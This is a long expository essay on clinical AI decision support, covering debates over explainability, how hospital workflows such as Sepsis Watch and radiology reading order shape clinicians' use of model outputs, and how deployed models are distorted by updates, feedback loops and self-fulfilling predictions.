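Some studies have found that explanations improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, reports this for explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a favourable result, but its participants received only correct advice. So did the doctors who reviewed X-rays in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Neither study can show whether an explanation would help someone reject incorrect advice.

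Gambetti and colleagues describe a program that estimated the risk of complications after surgery and showed physicians the three features that contributed most to each prediction. The physicians classified patients' risk better after using it. Since they received the prediction and the features together, the prediction alone may have been enough to produce the improvement.

Clinicians may not read explanations at all. William Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals to decide whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. Explanations of the AI's recommendations were available on optional pages, but participants opened them only 9% of the time. Just over half opened one at least once, and when they did, it took up about a quarter of their time on the case.

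Clinicians rarely opened the explanations, yet they often kept to their own decision when the recommendation was wrong, so the explanations can't account for much of this. They also had the patient's data and a national guide to switching antibiotics, which probably helped more. Experiments that put the explanation on the main screen may therefore overestimate how much it helps or harms decisions on a busy ward.

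### Should hospitals insist on explanations?

Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explainability out of medical AI threatens basic values of medical ethics. If nobody can explain a recommendation, a patient may not be able to give informed consent to it, and a doctor who disagrees with the software has no good way to resolve the conflict. They later qualified this position, arguing that the value of explainability depends on who uses a system, for what, and how well researchers have validated it.

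The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never made such demands of other treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks the important thing is to test carefully whether a system is accurate and does patients good. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that people can have good reason to trust an opaque algorithm's results if it is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes validation, tests of robustness and a record of past success. They add that a reliable result does not by itself settle what a doctor should do.

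One participant in the ultrasound study, whose view was much like London's, wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, and agreed with its estimate on every image. Always agreeing is reasonable when the software is much more accurate than the user, but the participant could not have caught any serious error that way. Validation also usually tests the software's output, while the patient receives the joint decision. In both the ultrasound and radiology experiments, the software alone did better than clinicians who used it, so its accuracy would have been a poor estimate of theirs.

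Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models in the first place, which makes individual outputs easier to judge. Suppose a stroke score includes two points for a previous stroke, and the patient tells her doctor that it was a migraine. The doctor can subtract the two points, but couldn't correct a deep network this way, even with a good heat map.

People can still miss a model's errors when the model is interpretable. The ultrasound software followed a design that Rudin helped to develop and compared images with stored examples as part of its calculation, but its explanations produced no significant improvement. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became worse at correcting a model's errors when a supposedly more interpretable presentation gave them more to think about. Researchers also use "interpretable" loosely. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy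 using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin's preference for interpretable models but explains its model's predictions with SHAP, a post hoc method.

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called explanations of individual outputs a "false hope". They argued that a doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the network found in the highlighted area, and will tend to assume it found what she would have looked for. They recommended thorough validation instead, though they accepted that explanations can help developers find faults. Also in 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues argued that post hoc explanations don't give users a real understanding of a model, because they describe a simpler approximation of it. They said regulators should concentrate on whether the system is safe and effective.

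Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations, though approximate, can give users a working understanding of a system, make clinicians who use it more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The claim about understanding is plausible, since even an imperfect list of the factors a model uses can show a doctor that it ignores blood pressure. Results on accuracy vary between experiments, and the evidence that explanations help clinicians reject more wrong advice is weak. An explanation can direct a doctor to a genuine finding in the patient, but the finding itself justifies her decision, and she could cite it just as well if the software had not pointed it out.

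Ghassemi and Amann disagree less than they appear to, because Ghassemi's objection is about judging a single output, while Amann's strongest argument is about what doctors owe patients. A hospital could accept both by requiring tests that show doctors perform well with the software, including when it is wrong, and by expecting doctors to give patients medical reasons for treatment. It would then use explanations where they had passed such tests.

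### What an explanation reveals about the joint decision

An explanation can show how the software's procedure *f* turned the recorded data *x* into the output *a*. The decision *d* also depends on the clinician's private knowledge *z* and her working conditions *c*. If she sees an explanation *e*, it becomes one more thing that may influence her:

*d* = *g*(*x*, *z*, *a*, *e*, *c*)

An explanation's effect on a clinician's decision is the difference between that decision and the one she would have made with the same software output but no explanation. Nobody can observe this effect, or the influence of the output itself, in a single case.

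The man with chest pain had a risk score that was too low because of a laboratory mix-up. A list of the points in the score would show an investigator that a normal blood test had kept it low, which could lead her to the mix-up. But the list would be the same whether or not the score had affected the doctor's decision.

The explanation can even make the doctor's reasoning harder to reconstruct. If her notes read "low risk, score 12%", the investigator at least knows she saw the score. If they read "low risk, normal blood test, normal ECG", she may have had those reasons before she looked at the screen, or copied them from the software's explanation.

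## How does the workflow determine what clinicians see and can check?

In the experiments on explanations, clinicians had the software's output in front of them from the start. In a hospital, other people have usually decided whether a clinician sees an output, when she sees it and what she can compare it with. Most of these decisions don't appear in the patient's record.

One example is Sepsis Watch, which the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using in November 2018. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped to build it, trace the path of an alert in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). A deep learning model estimates the risk of sepsis from the patient's electronic record. If the risk is high, a card with the patient's details appears on an iPad. The nurse monitoring the iPad phones the emergency doctor and reports the risk category. If the doctor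 agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse follows the case on the iPad until the treatment is complete.

The doctor therefore acts on a colleague's report of the output. The earlier formula for her decision needs a small change:

*d* = *g*(*x*, *z*, *m*, *c*)

The nurse's message, *m*, depends on the software's output, *a*, on what the nurse noticed in the patient's chart, and on how she worded the message, so an investigator who recovered the exact score would still not know what the doctor heard.

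### Who sets the threshold?

Somebody has to choose the score at which an alert goes out. A doctor at Duke described the difficulty to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote about the project in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). If the threshold is too low, alerts come so often that people ignore them, and if it is too high, patients may come to harm.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the hospital is considering two thresholds.

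| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 205 | 18% |
| High | 30 | 45 | 40% |

The low threshold finds 15 more cases but causes 160 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is and how much work a false alarm causes. The nurse or doctor who receives the alert has often had no part in this judgement about values and staffing.

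The number of sepsis cases found also depends on how nurses respond to alerts. If they follow up 90% of alerts at the high threshold but only half at the low one, and are no better at picking out the real cases, they would reach 27 patients with sepsis at the high threshold and only 22 or 23 at the low one, even though the low threshold is more sensitive.

A doctor can learn from experience how often the alerts she receives are right, but she can't learn this way about patients below the threshold, because she receives no message about them. She gets no alert for a patient just below the threshold, the same as for one with no sign of infection. Sepsis Watch sorts patients into no risk, low risk, high risk and septic. The nurse can open a patient's scores over time, but a doctor who hears only "high risk" does not know whether the patient has just crossed the threshold or has been far above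 it for hours.

### What does an override show?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after too many irrelevant ones. Duke's hospital had experienced it with an earlier, cruder warning system. According to Elish, nurses dismissed 63.4% of that system's alerts.

Clinicians often override drug safety alerts, the most studied kind of alert. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found override rates between 49% and 96%. In 2024, Felisberto and colleagues pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an average override rate of about 90%.

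Many overrides are correct. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that clinicians at a large American teaching hospital overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, clinicians therefore overrode about 44 appropriately and about 29 inappropriately, and accepted 27. In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues found that reviewers judged 82% of overrides appropriate, but that actual or potential harm from a drug was about six times as common after the inappropriate ones. Neither hospital could have learned from its override rate alone how many overrides were dangerous.

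A single override is also ambiguous. Suppose an alert warns of bleeding when a patient on warfarin is about to receive co-trimoxazole. One doctor closes the alert unread. Another reads it but continues because the patient has taken the two drugs together before without trouble. A third keeps both drugs but orders an extra blood test because of the alert. The log records all three responses as "overridden", although the alert changed the third patient's care.

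Rejecting a suggested diagnosis is good evidence that a clinician checks the software's output, but dismissing a pop-up alert is not. Closing an alert is usually the quickest way to continue working, so a clinician who never reads alerts will override nearly all of them. A manager who takes overrides as a sign of independent judgement could therefore praise the clinicians who pay the least attention to alerts.

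Hussain, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *Thinking Together* (2017) that a pop-up alert often locks the windows behind it until the clinician responds, and that clinicians usually can't reopen it afterwards. A clinician may therefore have to respond without being able to check the blood test that would settle the question, and may be unable to reread the alert if someone asks about it later.

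### People between the software and the doctor

At Duke, the nurses who watched the iPad belonged to the hospital's rapid response team, which normally goes to patients who suddenly get worse. Now they were phoning emergency doctors with unrequested advice about patients the doctors were already treating. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, one of the team's leaders, had no good answer when doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient.

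The nurses found ways to make the calls more welcome. *Disruption and Repair*, Data & Society's introduction to a talk with Sarro, mentions that they used their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call such efforts repair because the new system had disturbed relations between staff and someone had to mend them.

This work makes it hard to tell what the software contributed. A doctor who starts antibiotics after a call may have responded to the risk category, to a detail the nurse added from the chart, or to an experienced nurse's worry. Evaluators who compare patients before and after the launch attribute the effects of all three to the system. A hospital that bought the same model but gave the iPad to someone with less standing might get quite different results.

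There is less evidence about how Sepsis Watch affects Duke's patients than some summaries suggest. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with treatment guidelines, but the compliance figures it gives predate the launch. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested how well the model predicts sepsis at another health system, Summa Health, but a hospital cannot use the results to predict how its doctors will respond to the telephone calls.

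Results from San Diego are more encouraging. There, a different model, COMPOSER, sends alerts to nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis. Brooks reports for the medical publisher Relias Media that deaths in hospital were 17% lower in the 145 days after the launch than in the 705 days before it, and compliance with the recommended treatment was 10% higher. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so other changes over those two years may explain part of the difference. The results also reflect what the model and the nurses did together.

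In some hospitals, a group discusses the software's output before a decision is made. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes children's emergency departments where a score above the threshold interrupts the nurse with an alert, and the staff then call a "sepsis huddle". A group may catch a mistake that one person would miss. But unless somebody records who said what, it is even harder to establish later whether the decision was based on the score, the nurse's judgment or that of the most senior person in the huddle.

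In Thailand, people determined both what the software received and what happened to its output. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on eleven clinics where nurses photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes and a deep learning system checked the photographs for diabetic eye disease. The system had been accurate on good photographs, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that the nurses could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

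At first, the study's rules required every patient with a rejected image to see an eye specialist, who might be a long journey away. Knowing this, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Those patients never appeared in the software's records, so no one could have learned from its outputs that the referral rule was keeping people from being screened. The researchers later changed the rule so that a specialist reviewed rejected images before anyone had to travel.

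In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a larger study of the system at nine Thai primary care sites. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. The two were equally good at identifying healthy patients. The early difficulties came from the rooms, the connections and the referral rule, and did not show that the model was bad at reading retinas. The clinics could address these problems without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

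### What could the radiologists check?

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines what doctors do when an output does reach them and they disagree with it. The three researchers, who study technology in organisations, spent more than 500 hours over ten months with 40 radiologists in a large American teaching hospital, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews.

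The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published studies and gave no reasons for their outputs. In every department the radiologists formed a first judgement before considering the tool's output, and the two differed in most cases.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Circles on a chest CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months, marked normal or abnormal |
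| Other evidence | Neighbouring slices, contrast settings, earlier scans | Several views, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Looked again and kept the first answer |

A circle on a chest scan indicates a nodule at a particular place, and a radiologist can check this without knowing how the network found it. She can scroll through the neighbouring slices. If the white spot continues from one to the next, it is probably a blood vessel, whereas a nodule ends abruptly. She can also change the contrast to judge the spot's density, or look for it on a scan from five years ago. One radiologist examined three circles he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

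The bone age tool estimates how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth with hormones. It gives one age for the whole hand, such as "11 years 8 months", so there is no particular spot on the X-ray to examine. Radiologists at the hospital worked in whole years, matching the X-ray to a book of standard images. In one case, a radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool estimated close to ten. She compared the X-ray with the book again, found nothing new and kept her answer.

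The radiologists suspected that the tool gave more weight than they did to certain bones, such as those of the wrist, but they had no way to find out. Researchers had already developed heat maps for the underlying algorithm, but the hospital had not installed them. These might have shown which bones most influenced the output, although heat maps have a poor record of helping doctors judge an output.

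In published studies, the bone age tool and radiologists agreed on whether bone age was normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases. At the hospital, the tool's age estimate roughly matched the radiologists' in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right, because two estimates can differ by several months and still fall within the normal range. A doctor who sees the tool's exact estimate for every case will encounter far more disagreement than the published figure suggests.

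The breast radiologists could enlarge the image, compare the two breasts and look up earlier mammograms, so a lack of evidence does not explain what happened in their department. But they each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and the tool often marked scars and other harmless tissue they had already considered. The chest radiologists were busy too, but they thought the tool found nodules they would otherwise miss, and they made time for it. One of them delayed a case and telephoned a technician when the tool's results failed to load.

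Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether doctors question an output depends on whether they expect it to reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich the other evidence is. This is plausible, but the chest department had an advantage on several of these factors at once, and three departments are too few to separate their effects. The researchers could show that the chest radiologists used the software more thoughtfully, but without long-term information about the patients, they could not show that the radiologists' final diagnoses were more accurate.

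They call the chest radiologists' practice "engaged augmentation". They use the term unengaged "augmentation" for doctors who open the output but do not relate it to their own knowledge, and put the second word in quotation marks because they think nothing is being augmented. Such a doctor officially reviews each case with the software's help, but they argue that in practice she either accepts or ignores the output blindly, which makes the arrangement much closer to automation.

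The argument is clearly right for a doctor who accepts every output. Her decision *d* always matches the output *a*, so the hospital would get the same decisions without her. The argument does not fit a doctor who ignores every output, since the hospital would get the same decisions without the software. This second case is closer to what Lebovitz and colleagues mostly saw in the breast and bone age departments. In both cases, only one party has decided, while the paperwork suggests two. The bone age tool made this especially easy because it entered its estimate in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case. If she signed the draft without changing it, a later reader could not tell whether she agreed with the estimate or had just left it there.

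### Does it matter who reads first?

Hospitals combine human and machine readings in several ways. Researchers have nicknamed the order "Hound" when the human reads first and "Ram" when the AI does, according to Wilson, Natali and colleagues in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*.

When software is a **first reader**, the clinician starts from its finding. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often than those who saw it from the start, whether the output was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first seems to have made them more independent of the AI but also less willing to reconsider their own answers.

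When the software is a **second reader**, the clinician looks at the case first and then consults the software, as the chest and breast radiologists did. Older mammogram programs worked this way for years, with disappointing results. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared over 600,000 mammograms read with and without these programs, and radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Those programs were much weaker than current ones, and the study was not a randomised trial.

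A second reader can also work independently, but its reading can lose influence when radiologists later discuss the case. In a Swedish trial, Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist plus the software detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. If any reader flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. They were less likely to recall women flagged only by the software than women flagged only by one radiologist, but among the women recalled, those flagged only by the software were more likely to have cancer.

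As a **simultaneous aid**, the software marks the image while the clinician is looking at it. During a colonoscopy, for example, it draws a box around a possible polyp on the live video. Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials in 2023 and found that doctors using such software detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44% of patients, compared with 36% for doctors without it. The average benefit is well supported, but the doctor doesn't first judge the image without the software, so when she removes a polyp she can't say whether she would have noticed it without the box.

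A **triage tool** decides which cases people look at first, or how many people look. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 Swedish women, software scored each mammogram in one group. Those with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

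MASAI is the strongest evidence in this group that a hospital can safely let software route its cases, but it does not show why radiologists found more cancers. They also saw the risk scores, and on suspicious images they saw marks, so they may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they took greater care with high-scoring images, or both. A woman with a low score received one reading instead of two, and the radiologist who read her mammogram knew that the software had rated it low risk.

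Triage can also save time without changing the diagnosis. At four American stroke centres, Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the team by phone. Procedures to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner.

In 2025 the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for AI and radiologists to have separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* lists their options. The software can prepare the case before the radiologist interprets it, the radiologist can interpret the case and leave tasks such as drafting the report to the software, or the software can handle routine cases alone and pass on the difficult ones. Separate roles would make it clearer who did what, but in the last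 arrangement the radiologist never sees a difficult case that the software has classed as routine.

### Why nobody sees the whole path

In the 1980s the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a navy ship worked out its position. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another passed them on by telephone, and another drew the lines on a chart. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, meaning that a group of people and their instruments can solve a problem when each handles only part of it.

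Hussain and colleagues apply the idea to decision support. They describe a hospital's system as a set of roles filled by people and programs, and the artefacts that carry information between those roles, such as alerts, faxes and telephone calls. Artefacts differ in what they preserve. A fax stays until someone throws it away, whereas a spoken sentence leaves no record unless the listener writes it down.

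At Duke, the people on the path of a single alert would typically know the following.

| Person | What she knows | What she may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its threshold and every patient's score | What the nurse and the doctor said to each other |
| Nurse with the iPad | The patient's category, past scores and chart | How the patient looks |
| Emergency doctor | The patient, and what the nurse said | The score, and which patients fell just below the threshold |

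The doctor and the nurse each know enough to do their own jobs well. The nurse studies the scores so that the doctor can work faster. But this division of work also means that when the doctor asks over the phone why the software flagged her patient, the nurse can't tell her, and the developer, who might know something about the reason, isn't on the call.

The people who decide may not be near a computer. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) report in *Unremarkable AI* that, at the American hospitals they worked with, senior doctors made decisions about implanting mechanical heart pumps on ward rounds, in corridors and in meetings, while nurse practitioners and other staff used the computers. They therefore put a small chart of the patient's predicted survival in the corner of the slides for the weekly meeting, and tried it with invented patients. At one hospital the staff sat by rank at a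 40-seat table, and most were too far away to read the screen. If the minutes had said that the meeting saw the prediction, that would have been true of only a few people in the room.

Hussain and colleagues reviewed 255 papers on decision support and found that about one in seven did not describe how the advice reached the clinician. In nine papers, a pharmacist filtered the software's suggestions before a doctor saw them, but none of the nine gave enough detail to reconstruct the arrangement. Readers therefore can't tell whether the doctors ignored the software's advice or the pharmacist never passed it on.

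Distributed cognition helps locate where information is lost between the software and the decision, but it does not measure how much each loss matters. To find out whether clinicians treat patients differently when they hear "high risk" by telephone than when they see the score, a hospital would have to try both.

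## What becomes harder to see as a system stays in use?

Even if a hospital tests how its clinicians respond to a program's outputs, the result describes the program, the patients and the clinicians as they were during the test. All three can change as the program is used. The developer may release a new version, treatment prompted by the program's alerts may change what happens to patients, and clinicians may become better or worse at working without the program.

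### When an update changes the software

A doctor who works with a program for months learns when to trust its outputs. She may notice that its pneumonia alerts are reliable in young adults but not in patients with old lung scars. This knowledge becomes part of *g*, her way of turning outputs into decisions, and she probably never writes it down.

Developers update models because of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. For example, new record software may store the same facts in a different format, or a celebrity's diagnosis may send many more people to the doctor worried about the same condition. Retraining on recent data can restore a model's accuracy, but it can also change the output for particular patients in unintended ways.

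Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Suppose two patients have the same relevant findings, but the software gives them different diagnoses because one comes in May and the other in June, after an update. The doctor can't tell whether the new version has corrected an error or introduced one. A heat map would not help, because it describes only the current version. The same problem can arise between two hospitals that each retrain the model on their own patients' data.

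An update that makes the software more accurate can still make the joint decisions worse. Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the doctor has learned to recognise the other 20. She accepts the software's answer in the 80 and decides the 20 herself, getting 15 of them right, so 95 patients receive the correct diagnosis. The new version is right in 90 cases: 74 of the original 80 and 16 of the 20. If she carries on as before, she accepts 6 new errors and still gets 15 of the 20 right, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 95 to 89.

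Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people working with software performed worse after an update and recovered as they learned how the new version behaved. The participants were crowd workers doing an artificial task with immediate feedback. A doctor who learns the outcome weeks later, or never, might take much longer to adjust.

One of three remedies Hatherley considers is a "bi-factual" explanation, which would compare two real cases to show why the current version of the software diagnosed one condition in June when the earlier version diagnosed another in May. Developers have done little work on these explanations, and like other post hoc explanations, they might make a bad update sound reasonable.

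Developers could also issue an update card with each new version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. This would be impractical for a model that changes every other day. A card would also describe the model in general, whereas a doctor wants to know about a particular patient. Still, if a card read "now less reliable after chest surgery", she would know which cases to start checking again.

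The remaining proposal is to make updates more compatible, using a score that Bansal and colleagues defined:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

In the example above, the score is 74/80, or 92.5%. A developer could require a higher score before releasing an update, but would usually have to give up some of the gain in accuracy. Calculating the score also requires knowing which answers were right, and Hatherley points out that sepsis has no universally agreed definition or test.

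He concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice until better remedies exist. The stroke score supports this. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version without the point for female sex, which would lower the 76-year-old woman's score from 4 to 3. Any doctor can see exactly why the score changed, but the doctor and anyone who later reviewed the decision would still need to know which version the software was using.

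Advice from clinical guidelines and colleagues also changes, sometimes without explanation, but Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why. The problem arises only where developers update their products. Hanhart and Zohar note that the diagnostic systems they discuss are fixed when regulators clear them and do not learn from the clinicians who overrule them.

### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

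Hospitals usually monitor software by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients. This comparison is less reliable than it would be for a weather forecast, because a medical prediction is supposed to affect the outcome.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 50 of the 100 would deteriorate, and so would 18 of the other 900. The hospital gives the flagged patients extra treatment, which prevents 30 of the 50 cases.

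| | Without extra treatment | With treatment prompted by the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of flags that look right | 50% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 50/68 ≈ 74% | 20/38 ≈ 53% |

(Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorate whom the model had flagged.) The model has not changed, and 30 patients have avoided harm, yet both measures of accuracy have fallen sharply. In general,

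share of flags that look right = 50% × (1 − share of cases prevented).

The model therefore looks most accurate in a hospital where everyone ignores it. A manager who saw the figure fall to 20% might switch the software off. She might be right, because exactly the same figures could come from a model that had really become worse and a treatment that did nothing.

Suppose a doctor on the ward sees 80 flagged patients who do not deteriorate. Treatment prevented deterioration in 30 of them, and the other 50 would not have deteriorated anyway, but an individual patient's record does not show which group the patient belongs to. If she counts all 80 as false alarms, she will learn to trust the software less than it deserves.

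### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can become self-fulfilling when a bad prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited.

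Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The usual measure of how well a model separates patients is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Withholding radiotherapy from the fast-growing group leads to 20 more deaths but raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears more accurate.

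In a hypothetical case, a model predicts that a patient will die within six months, his doctors spare him a burdensome treatment, and he dies after four months. A reviewer looking at this record alone would find nothing suspicious, because the prediction looks correct and the decision humane. Doctors do use prognosis in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

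A proof shows that a rise or fall in AUROC can mean either benefit or harm, depending on which patients the hospital treated before it had the predictions and how it uses them now.

| Use of the model | Treatment before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
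| Treat those with the best outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those with the best outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The example of the 100 flagged patients belongs in the first row, and the radiotherapy example in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a range of ordinary treatment effects and found that the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

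Another common test is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to outcomes. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them would survive. That gap would be a warning if the hospital could rule out other causes, such as sicker patients.

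These proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so they can't look up their result in the table. But even this simple case shows that accuracy after deployment doesn't prove a model is safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the FDA's principles for monitoring medical software nevertheless focus mostly on predictive performance.

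### Models that learn from each other's effects

Updating can turn this distortion into a fault in the model. Suppose the hospital with the 100 flagged patients retrains its model on the new records, in which such patients deteriorate only 20% of the time. If the model flags patients with a risk of 30% or more, the new version will flag none of them. Staff will stop the extra treatment, and the number who deteriorate will return to 50. A developer can avoid this by taking the treatment into account, but only if the records show who received it and why.

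Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. They built models that predicted death and acute kidney injury, and assumed that some predictions led to effective treatment. After a single retraining on the altered records, the models' specificity, the share of unaffected patients they leave unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%.

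A model can also distort the data for another model. When the researchers developed the mortality model after the kidney injury model was already in use, the mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Some patients with dangerous-looking test results now survived because of the kidney alert, so those results no longer predicted death as well. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

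The size of these effects depends on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works. The researchers had to assume both figures, and a real hospital rarely knows either. If a hospital runs a dozen models, the team responsible for one may not know that another model has altered the data theirs uses.

### A score that follows the doctor's suspicion

Clinicians can also influence a model's output before they see it, because some of the recorded data it uses reflects what they already think. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. A model may learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, and raise her patient's score because she ordered one.

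The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, seems to have done something like this. Its first version used a weighted sum of facts from the record, including whether the patient had received antibiotics. Hanhart and Zohar report that its AUROC was 0.63 in the outside validation where it missed most patients with sepsis. One of the researchers says in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own, more favourable analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

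Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much the timing matters. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, and varied that time. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

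| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one order suggesting that they suspected sepsis before the patient met the criteria. A model can therefore appear to predict sepsis early when its output only reflects what staff have already noticed. When Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions made after such an order, the model did no better than chance.

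Reliance on clinicians' orders explains only part of the decline. Data of every kind is also scarcer early in a stay. The researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than the Epic model's, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the model may have looked poor in the earlier validation because its alerts had helped to prevent sepsis, like the successful flags in the worked example. This is possible in principle but unlikely here because, as Kamran and colleagues point out, the earlier study got similar results after leaving out the hospital stays in which the model could have sent alerts. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's reply that other organisations using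 the same model in different workflows had reported benefits to patients. Both Epic and Kamran's group could be right, since an alert may prompt a busy team to act even when it gives doctors no new information.

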